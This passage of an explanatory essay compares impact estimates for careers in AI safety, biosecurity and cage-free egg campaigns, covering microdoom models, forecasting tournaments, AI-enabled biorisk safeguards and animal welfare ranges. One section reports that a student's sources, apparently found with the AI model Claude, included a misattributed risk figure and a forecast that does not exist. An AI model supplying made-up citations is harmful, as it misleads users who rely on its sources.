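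The 2025 count covers organisations that focus on AI safety, so it only roughly measures how many people do the work. Critics pointed out that it misses many academics and Chinese research groups, and that it includes people at broader institutes who mostly study other things. An informal estimate puts the field at about 2,000 people. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety inside the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

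If the field has 1,100 to 2,000 workers, the next one averts 9 to 16 microdooms, rather than the 50 that the model gave for a field of 350. Even this range is probably too high for someone starting a career, because the number of technical workers has grown by about 21% a year. If a field of 2,000 kept growing at that rate, it would have about 13,500 people after ten years, and the next worker would then avert only 1.3 microdooms. Growth could be faster, since training fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone, although many of them may not find jobs in the field.

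### The ceiling and the curve

The 20-point ceiling is an assumption. It can be right only if the risk would be at least 20% without the field. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower would need a lower ceiling, which reduces the next worker's estimated effect. With a ceiling of 3 points, the 2,001st worker adds 1.3 microdooms instead of 9.

Bensinger's median of 20% does not support the model's 20-point ceiling, because the two measure different things. The median is the gap between the research humanity will actually do and an enormous effort, whereas the model counts its 20 points from a field of one worker. In the model, the first 2,000 workers have already achieved 13 of those points, so less than 7 remain. Specialists in 2021 apparently thought more than that could still be gained.

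The ideal size of 100,000 is just as arbitrary but matters much less. Raising it to 10 million lowers the 2,001st worker's effect from about 9 microdooms to about 6.

The logarithmic curve is harder to judge. Researchers presumably start with the problems that look most promising, so later recruits should achieve less. But taken literally, the formula implies that a lone worker achieves nothing, since ln(1) is zero, and that the second lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. It also implies that the first 350 people achieved half of what 100,000 could.

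Returns to adding researchers might even increase for a while. A line of research may make no progress until someone builds an organisation around it, in which case the fiftieth person to join could contribute more than the fifth. Timing also matters because some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people in the last year before a dangerous system appears may not be able to do what ten could have done over a decade. Nobody has measured how much a workforce of any size reduces the risk, so there are no data to show which curve is right.

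### Who would have done the job instead

The figure of 9 microdooms for the 2,001st worker assumes that her joining increases the field from 2,000 people to 2,001. If she takes a job from an equally good candidate who then leaves the field, it still has 2,000 people and she has made no difference. If that candidate finds another safety job, she has added a worker.

Hazem assumes that 30% of a newcomer's contribution would not have happened otherwise, and describes this as a judgement call because no measurements were found. This would reduce the 9 microdooms to 2.6. As evidence, Hazem cites MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, which reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable, but it could as easily be a sign that they are, since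 competition for each position is increasing.

It is also unclear how good the next candidate would be. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests many potential replacements, but several also leave places empty, presumably because the selectors think the next-best applicants aren't good enough. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) treats technical talent as the bottleneck for safety work and investigates whether IT consulting firms, which employ millions of people, could supply more of it. If they could, the field would gain a great deal, but each newcomer would be easier to replace.

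A newcomer also has to guess how productive she will be. In a variant of the microdooms model, 10% of the workers account for 90% of the impact. With 350 workers and a total risk reduction of 10 percentage points, the mean is 286 microdooms per worker, but the median worker accounts for only 31. Even a worker at the 90th percentile, with 269, is below the mean.

Academic output is less lopsided than this. Hazem cites a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, so their average was 0.3 times the overall average. Hazem's calculator applies a multiplier of 0.3 to a newcomer's first two years, 0.7 to the next two, and 0.8 after that. These multipliers are at least based on data, but the data measure research output, and a researcher could publish a lot without affecting the risk.

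Someone who doesn't yet know where she will fall in the distribution should use the mean before starting, because it includes her small chance of being exceptional. Most people will later find that they are below the mean. A researcher who has learned after five years that she is near the median should use the median, which in the lopsided version is about a ninth of what she expected at the start.

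### Work that raises the risk

None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that safety work does harm. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, called this its biggest omission. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. He also worries, with less confidence, that research on making today's systems behave draws people away from the longer-term problem of controlling much more capable ones.

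Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that the whole difficulty is having a positive effect at all. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it takes up other people's attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. A bad paper that wastes a few afternoons does far less harm than a real advance does good, but there may be a great many bad papers for each advance.

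The largest harm may have come from warnings about AI. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the main effects of concern about existential risk was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, some of the first people to worry about the danger hastened it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that small disasters prompt society to adopt safeguards, so a researcher who prevents them might leave the world less prepared for a large one. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

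Hazem suggested accounting for possible harm by assuming a 90% chance that the field lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. That would reduce the expected effect by only a fifth. With a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it, the expected effect falls by four-fifths, from 9 microdooms to 1.8 for the 2,001st worker. If each chance is 50%, the expected effect is zero.

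A model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities starts from less favourable odds than Hazem's. According to another commenter, its default settings give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect is good. That means a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

Dickens thought adjusting these percentages was the wrong response. He advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. His advice is sensible even for someone who thinks he is too pessimistic about past safety work, because different kinds of safety work can do harm in different ways, and she can't judge a particular job offer from one percentage for the whole field.

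### Two calculations from spring 2026

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety and earning money to give away, and published a calculation in April 2026 to compare them. Hazem set out to be sceptical and wanted a lower limit for the value of a safety career. The main steps were:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
2. Each doubling of all the safety research ever done lowers that chance by 5% of its value.
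3. A student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. After allowing for inexperience, this amounts to 1.7 years of research, compared with about 15,000 for the field.
4. Only 30% of the student's contribution is additional.

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. The personal risk reduction is therefore:

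0.00016 × 5% × 0.75% × 30% ≈ 0.00000002, or 0.02 microdooms

That is one chance in 50 million. Hazem multiplied the risk reduction by 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, and valued each life at $4,000, the amount that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell need to save one. This made the career equivalent to $13.6 million in donations. Working backwards from that total gives about 0.04 microdooms, so the published inputs and result don't quite match.

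A bigger problem was that Hazem had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Not even its most optimistic forecaster had gone as low as 0.75%. Hazem had also cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that doesn't exist. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources, could not say where the 0.75% had come from, and had probably not checked it. A correction at the top of the post says that other numbers are likely to be wrong too, and presents the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

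Correcting 0.75% to 25% makes the estimate 33 times as large, between 0.6 and 1.3 microdooms. The mistake understated the value of a safety career, so it does not undermine Hazem's claim to have found a lower limit. But the estimate also ignores the chance that a career does harm, and this does undermine the claim, because a career that might raise the risk has no lower limit above zero.

Another calculation from the same spring measured the value of safety work in years of life. Its middle estimate assumes that the field has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and that 2,500 researchers share the credit, which gives each of them 10 microdooms. Its low estimate assumes a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 point, with the credit shared among 10,000 researchers, which gives each of them 0.01 microdooms. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. The author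 also expected that some researchers do more harm than good, but found that people disagree about which ones.

| Calculation | Effect of one career, in microdooms |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic model, 2,001st worker | 9 |
| Linear model | 10 |
| Life-years, middle estimate | 10 |
| Life-years, low estimate | 0.01 |
| Hazem, with a 0.75% risk | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Hazem, with a 25% risk | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The life-years calculation gives an average effect per researcher and doesn't adjust for replacement or inexperience. Applying Hazem's adjustments for both would reduce its middle estimate from 10 microdooms to about 1.4, close to Hazem's corrected figure.

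The Samotsvety member also reported that an independent estimate was close to the corrected calculator's result. But this agreement is weak evidence, because all these calculations depend on a guess about how much the field achieves. Hazem's 5% per doubling came from a forum comment that suggested a range of 5% to 10%. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a 5% cut is 1 percentage point per doubling, close to the 1.2 points in the logarithmic model, which also relied on a guess.

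## What pandemic specialists think their work prevents

Unlike AI researchers, pandemic specialists can count past disasters. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that influenza killed more than 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic and that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many over the twentieth century. The plague of Justinian killed about 25 million people in the sixth century, over a tenth of the world's population. These records help forecasters estimate how often large natural outbreaks occur.

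### Counting past outbreaks

Samotsvety's forecasters counted four natural pandemics in the past 100 years that were bad enough to kill more than a million people in a year: the influenza pandemics that began in 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That is a 4% chance a year, and over ten years:

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ = 33.5%

The forecasters then adjusted their starting figure of 33.5% for what has changed. Treatments are better and governments learned something from COVID-19, but people may refuse to accept restrictions again. After these adjustments, their pooled forecast was 22%. The starting figure came from a 100-year count that just excludes the 1918 influenza. Including it would raise the figure to about 38%, which is a small change by the standards of AI forecasting.

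Participants in the 2022 tournament, the XPT, did the same for larger outbreaks. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that teams most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued to 2100, the chance of at least one such outbreak by then would be 20% to 24%. The final forecasts for natural pathogens were much lower, at 3.6% for the median superforecaster and 8.1% for the median expert on biological risk.

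The gap of 12 to 20 percentage points roughly measures how much safer forecasters think the world has become. They mostly credited vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. But part of the gap does not come from prevention. Many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck populations that had never been exposed to the disease, and few populations are now so isolated.

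### Pathogens without a record

Deliberate biological attacks have also happened, but rarely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases or possible cases of states using biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, the deadliest of which killed an estimated 30,000 people. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths, killing five people.

No confirmed attack has killed close to a million people, so forecasters must decide what counts as a precedent. One Samotsvety forecaster assumed the equivalent of about three such events in 2,000 years, or 1.5% a decade, after reading about the siege of Caffa in 1346. The besiegers used the bodies of plague victims as weapons and may have brought the Black Death to Europe. Williams cites historians who doubt that the siege mattered much. Even if it did, it is weak evidence about what a modern laboratory could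 make.

Human extinction has no precedent, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to a Christmas Island rat species that disease wiped out, and to the Western Abenaki of North America, who lost 98% of their population after Europeans arrived. Some diseases kill nearly everyone they infect if untreated, and others reach nearly everyone, but none does both. Natural selection often works against that combination, but pandemic specialists worry that biotechnology could produce it.

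### The tournament's biological forecasts

These are the XPT's median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
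| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures in the two 10% rows add up to a 1.8% chance of a biological global catastrophe, and the experts' add up to 3.85%. Hadshar explains in a write-up of the tournament's results that the organisers never asked for the total.

The two groups nearly agreed about natural catastrophes. For engineered pathogens, the experts' probability was about 2.6 times the superforecasters' at the 1% threshold, nearly four times at the 10% threshold, and 100 times for extinction. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe implies that the experts expected a third of engineered-pathogen catastrophes to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expected about one in 80. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether anyone would survive such a catastrophe, whereas with AI they disagreed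 mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

The biorisk experts' figures for catastrophe and extinction come from only seven people. The organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments might help somebody plan an attack, so participants answered them in a later survey without giving reasons. Of the 14 biorisk experts who had started, eight were graduate students. In reply to a reader's question, Williams and her co-authors said they expected these experts to be more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference, because of how the tournament recruited.

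The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by then was zero. Some may have given the most likely number rather than an average. Williams suggests that others were considering routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

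Toby Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, about three times the experts' 1% for extinction. Some of the gap exists because his estimate also covers permanent collapse and has a later deadline. These differences can't explain why his estimate is so much higher than the superforecasters'. Even if every catastrophe they foresaw from an engineered pandemic became existential, their figure would be 0.8%, a quarter of Ord's.

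Some decisions depend heavily on which group is right. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) weighs the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger of getting new bioweapons sooner. In one version of its model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science is a mistake if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is enormously higher.

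### What safeguards would avert

None of these figures shows how much preventive work achieves. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* by asking the same people to estimate the risk with and without particular safeguards. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

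| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had two parts. AI companies would keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Governments of major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

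The safeguards lower the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. (The 1.5% figure is for a different scenario.) If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this reduction saves an average of at least 850 lives a year. This is the closest available substitute for an elicited estimate of what preventive work averts.

But the estimate assumes that a whole package of laws and company policies is in force. Suppose Dana campaigns for DNA screening and raises the chance that the package is adopted by 1 in 1,000. She then reduces the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 8.5 in a million. This isn't equivalent to 8.5 microdooms, because the threshold for a global catastrophe is about 8,000 times higher than 100,000 deaths, and the threshold for extinction is higher still.

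There is also some reason to doubt the rise in risk that the safeguards are supposed to cancel. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that this result raised the risk to 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, the median estimate was again 0.3%. Either the two groups differed, or people overstate in advance how much a test result would raise their estimates.

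That later survey accompanied a randomised trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not significant. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, expecting 30% and 40%.

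After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones could produce a different result. The same people said they would raise their forecast to 0.7% if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

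### The $250 billion calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to work out what prevention costs for each year of life it saves. Their formula is:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the money spent, N is the expected number of disasters in a century, L is the life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes.

For C they used $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. L is about 10¹⁶ life-years, from ten billion people living at any time for another 1.6 million years. For N, where the disaster is extinction, they tried three sources:

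- **A survey.** Attendees at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 0.05% chance of extinction by 2100 from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.
- **Laboratory research.** An earlier risk assessment put the yearly chance that American research on dangerous pathogens accidentally starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.
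- **Past attacks and wars.** In terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. They extended that pattern to an attack killing five billion people, and assumed one attack a year and extinction in a tenth of the very worst cases. A similar calculation for wars gave a somewhat lower risk.

They set R at 1%. With the survey's 2%, the cost is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year. The table also converts their results into the reduction in microdooms and the cost per life, counting a life as 50 years.

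| Source of N | Microdooms averted | Cost per life-year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5 to 200 | $0.125 to $5 | $6 to $250 |
| Laboratory research | 0.016 to 0.8 | $31 to $1,600 | $1,600 to $80,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.5 to 1.4 | $18 to $50 | $900 to $2,500 |

If the same money were spent on preventing smaller biological attacks, which kill up to 100,000 people, each life-year saved would cost between $250,000 and $250 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing extinction is more cost-effective, even on their lowest estimate of the risk.

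The 1% is an assumption. The World Bank had suggested that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie used that figure for ordinary attacks. They lowered it to 1% for extinction, reasoning that anyone designing a pathogen to cause extinction would design it to defeat medical defences. Lowering the figure is sensible, but 0.01% would be just as easy to defend and would make every cost in the table 100 times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say they knew of no quantitative assessment of how far the United States' health security spending, almost $13 billion in 2017, had reduced any biological risk.

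*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* later reused the 1% guess for extinction risk in general, at a cost of $1 billion a year, less than half of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

Their value for L is also generous, because it assumes that nothing else destroys humanity for 1.6 million years. If other dangers carried a 20% risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries, and each life-year would cost some 2,000 times as much. The original figure is closer to right if the danger is concentrated in this century. With a 5% discount rate, which gives distant generations almost no weight, the survey's risk figures still imply a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. Rich countries often accept up to $100,000 per life-year for health care. The other two sources imply between $190,000 and $16 million, so without future generations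 the case depends on a 2008 survey of conference attendees.

Several calculations in the last section put a single AI safety career at about 10 microdooms, while two of the three sources here put a $250 billion programme at less than 2. It is hard to believe that one researcher achieves more than all of that spending. Part of the difference arises because Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose cautious inputs and a programme that was not designed to prevent extinction. The rest probably arises because these guesses have so little in common.

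### Quiet years

Specialists who prevent an engineered pandemic can't measure their success by counting cases, as health workers did when they eradicated smallpox. Years without an epidemic are weak evidence that safeguards work, and the 2025 forecasts make it possible to estimate how weak. If the yearly risk is 1.25% without safeguards, the chance of ten years with no epidemic is 88%. If safeguards cut the risk to 0.4%, the chance is 96%. Someone who began with even odds on whether the safeguards work should be 52% confident after ten years without an epidemic, and would need about 270 such years to reach odds of 10 to 1.

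Specialists can track narrower measures in the meantime. Williams suggests forecasting the proportion of DNA companies that screen their orders, or the number of detected cases of a disease jumping from animals to people. Researchers can also repeat the novice trial. These measures show whether a particular barrier is getting stronger or weaker, though someone still has to judge how much that barrier matters.

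### A smaller risk with more left to do

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) puts existential risk at 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology. Even so, she thinks many generalists in AI safety (people good at operations, writing or research) should probably switch to biosecurity, partly because progress there is visible. Her other reasons are that far fewer people work on it and that much of the remaining work is straightforward: detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She particularly recommends the switch to people who can't tell whether their AI work does any good.

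Cotra's midpoints are 25% for AI risk and 2% for biological risk, so switching to biosecurity reduces total risk more if a person can remove a share of the biological risk more than 12.5 times as large as the share of AI risk she could remove. If doubling either field cuts its own risk by the same proportion, and 2,000 people work in AI safety, switching is better only if fewer than 160 people work on the worst pandemics. Cotra gives no headcounts. If she is right that biosecurity work is more tractable, the field could be larger than that and still be the better choice.

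Cotra says that biology is not her field and that she largely took the 1% to 3% from a colleague, who was hiring for the work she recommended. The XPT's median extinction forecasts give very different ratios of AI risk to pathogen risk. Experts in each field put the risk from AI at only three times the risk from pathogens (3% against 1%), which would make the switch much easier to justify. Superforecasters put it at about 32 times.

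The tournament's participants also said how they would divide 100 new generalist researchers among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one from AI. Hadshar suggests that participants saw work on AI risk as short of resources in 2022, when they were asked. AI safety has grown a great deal since then.

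The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that a comparison of existential risks leaves out the chance to make a future with AI go well, beyond surviving it. Cotra agreed that anyone working on this has a strong reason to keep doing so, but thought that most generalists in AI safety work on preventing takeover or misuse. She added that her figure for biology excludes pandemics that a hostile AI might start, which the same defences could help stop.

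The philosopher David Thorstad questioned the 1% to 3% estimate. He sees little evidence of any existential risk from biology, and said that people rarely tell him what they are afraid of. In reply, Cotra's colleague cited mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which he would consider an existential risk if the world were unprepared. This example shows what people fear, but not that the probability of such a catastrophe is 1% rather than the superforecasters' 0.01%. If the biological risk is 0.01% and the AI risk is still 25%, Cotra's generalist would have to be 2,500 times as effective in biosecurity as in AI for the move to make sense.

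## What animal advocates think their work achieves

Animal advocates work against a harm that is already happening, but they are uncertain whether the animals can suffer, whether a campaign will win, whether a company will keep its promise, and whether the company would have changed without the campaign.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Eva works for a charity that wants a supermarket chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The chain's eggs come from a million caged hens.

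| Claim | Eva's probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hens can suffer | 90% |
| The campaign wins a pledge | 40% |
| The chain keeps a pledge it has made | 70% |
| A chain that keeps its pledge would not have changed without the campaign | 60% |

chance that the campaign helps = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.151

For a million hens, that means about 151,000 are helped on average. Eva's own effect is smaller, because her colleagues would have campaigned without her. If she raises the chance of a pledge from 38% to 40%, the 0.4 in the calculation becomes 0.02, and she helps about 7,600 hens on average.

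The last probability is easy to get wrong. A company that can give up cages cheaply is more likely to keep its pledge, but also more likely to have given them up without the campaign. If only 30% of the chains that keep their pledges needed the campaign, Eva's effect is half as large.

Advocates can also try again. If the charity ran 20 campaigns like this one and their results were independent, the chance that none led to a kept pledge would be about 0.1% (0.72²⁰). But running more campaigns doesn't reduce the uncertainty behind the 90% in the first row, because if hens can't suffer, all 20 achieve nothing.

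### Whether a chicken, a fish or a shrimp can suffer

Rethink Priorities made the most thorough attempt to estimate that first probability, publishing figures for 11 farmed species. For each species, it estimated the probability of sentience, meaning the chance that the animal has experiences that feel good or bad. It also estimated the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in, as a fraction of the same difference in humans. If pleasures and pains are symmetrical, an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 has best and worst experiences half as intense as a human's.

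Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team estimated each animal's probability of sentience. The team started from estimates that three researchers had made in 2019. Reviewers then searched the scientific literature for traits that suggest sentience, such as learning to avoid a food that caused illness, and judged how likely each species was to have each trait. The team ran 10,000 simulations to turn these judgements into scores. It raised an animal's probability of sentience if the animal scored higher than processes that humans sometimes carry out unconsciously. An exponent of ¼ limits the size of the change. Duffy calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary and says ½ or ⅙ would have been equally justified.

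The method for welfare ranges was similar. The reviewers looked for traits connected with emotion, learning and decision-making. The team then divided each animal's score by a human's, assuming that humans have all the traits. It did this in eight ways and weighted them equally. It also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, and multiplied the results by the probability of sentience.

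| Species | Median probability of sentience | Median welfare range, adjusted for sentience | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 90% | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 33% | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Salmon | 33% | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 31% | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The similar probabilities for carp, salmon and shrimp are less informative than they look, because all three are based on the 2019 starting estimate for crabs. The team hadn't studied sentience in shrimp, and the 2019 estimates didn't cover carp or salmon. Evidence about the two fish moved their probabilities by only about two percentage points.

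For shrimp, the choice between the median and the mean also matters a great deal. In a version of the model that includes neuron counts, Duffy reports a median of 0.029 and a mean of 0.19. The mean is the right number for calculating an expected benefit, but it is so high only because of a small chance that a shrimp's experiences are about as intense as a human's. Someone who prefers surer gains might not want to rely on that chance. For chickens, the mean and the median are both about 0.33.

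The main criticism is that no amount of behavioural data can settle a comparison between species. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* calls this underdetermination, meaning that the same data support several conclusions. A fish that reacts less than a pig to an injury may feel less pain, or it may feel just as much and show it less. Counting traits doesn't solve this problem, because it works only if a trait indicates the same amount of feeling in every species. Rethink Priorities also recorded each trait as present or absent, which leaves out differences such as those between how humans and chickens care for their young.

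Rethink Priorities admits that it has no independent way to check its figures and calls them placeholders. Its own researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range (0.071) than salmon, but they left the result unchanged because they saw no principled way to correct it.

Rethink Priorities argues that sceptics should apply only modest discounts. Many traits are still unstudied, and the reviewers found few negative results, so it thinks a cut of 25% to 50% might be reasonable but one of 90% would not. It also assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and thinks that rejecting this would lower the figures by about two-thirds at most. Applying both maximum discounts would leave chickens at about 0.055. But these limits are judgements, and someone who thinks that traits are almost no evidence of intensity has no reason to accept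 them.

Fischer's *New Open Access Book* announces the book version of the project, which he edited for Oxford University Press. He stands by the looser claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones, and this could be true even if every number in the table is wrong.

### How many hens a dollar helps

*Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, a Rethink Priorities article by Saulius Šimčikas, estimates the effect of campaigns from 2005 to 2018 that persuaded companies to treat chickens better. It covers pledges to buy only cage-free eggs and to improve the welfare of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. The range in the title is Šimčikas's subjective 90% confidence interval, so it shows what one researcher believed, not what campaigners in general expect.

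For the cage-free pledges, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Companies that had made pledges used 210 to 270 million hens a year in the United States and 100 to 300 million elsewhere.
2. Of these, 79 to 180 million would have been cage-free without any campaigns, which leaves 240 to 390 million.
3. Companies would follow through for 48% to 84% of the hens.
4. The benefit would last 4 to 36 years.

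Multiplying the low ends of the last three steps gives 0.46 billion years of hen life, and multiplying the high ends gives 11.8 billion, about 26 times as much. The realistic range is narrower, because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. Most of the spread comes from step 4, where the high figure is nine times the low one.

Step 4 is so uncertain because it depends on when companies would have given up cages on their own. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy had assumed that campaigns brought the change forward by five years. He called this very conservative, since the companies might never have changed. But some pledges probably changed very little. Four of the six biggest worldwide pledges came from German retailers with about half of their shops in Germany, where over 90% of hens were already cage-free.

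The estimate also describes the average dollar spent in the past, when advocates could start with the companies that were easiest to persuade. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* divides the average for cage-free campaigns alone, 54 hen-years per dollar, by five to estimate 10.8 hen-years for an additional dollar. Newcomers to AI safety face the same gap between the average contribution and the next one, but in animal advocacy it affects donors as well as workers.

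To compare this with charities that help people, one needs the welfare range. Rethink Priorities gives an illustration in which a caged hen is half as badly off as she could possibly be and a cage-free hen a quarter as badly off. Moving one hen for one year then removes a quarter of the worst suffering she is capable of, and the benefit per dollar is:

years of healthy human life = hen-years × welfare range × 0.25

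If a dollar affects 10.8 hen-years and hens have the median welfare range of 0.332, it does as much good as 0.9 years of healthy human life. That is about 90 times the 0.00994 years per dollar that *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* uses for GiveWell's top charities. With the 5th-percentile welfare range of 0.002, the campaigns do about half as much good per dollar as those charities, so a donor who knew exactly how many hens each dollar affects could still not know which to support.

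### Pledges that have come due

Forecasts of whether companies would keep their pledges are much easier to check. Šimčikas collected several that others had made by 2019. One was a 60% chance that companies would follow through on cage-free pledges, and another was that 39% to 50% of companies would do so. Animal Charity Evaluators used an average of 53% for welfare pledges in general.

These now look too low, at least for the early deadlines. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, the coalition of animal groups that campaigns for such pledges.

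The forecasters weren't necessarily careless. Šimčikas assumed that advocates would spend little on making companies comply, though he expected them to spend more. They did keep up the pressure, so any estimate that uses the 92% should include what that pressure cost. The 92% is also a share of pledges, so a pledge from a single hotel may count as much as one from a national supermarket chain.

The many company pledges with a 2025 deadline have gone less well. The American supermarket group Kroger missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Hershey, Danone and Campbell's among the food manufacturers that use only cage-free eggs, but says Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their policies and missed the deadline.

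The failures are concentrated in certain regions. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a statement by advocates, lists ten international companies that promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%, and it is dropping its worldwide target. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its hotels in the United States comply, and none in Greater China do.

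MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025* describes a broader count by the charity Compassion in World Farming, which followed 852 pledges by 602 companies. On average, companies had completed 85% of the transition, up from 75% in 2023. In Thailand, the average was 41.3% among the five companies that gave figures. Companies with poor results have a reason not to publish them, so averages of published figures are probably too high.

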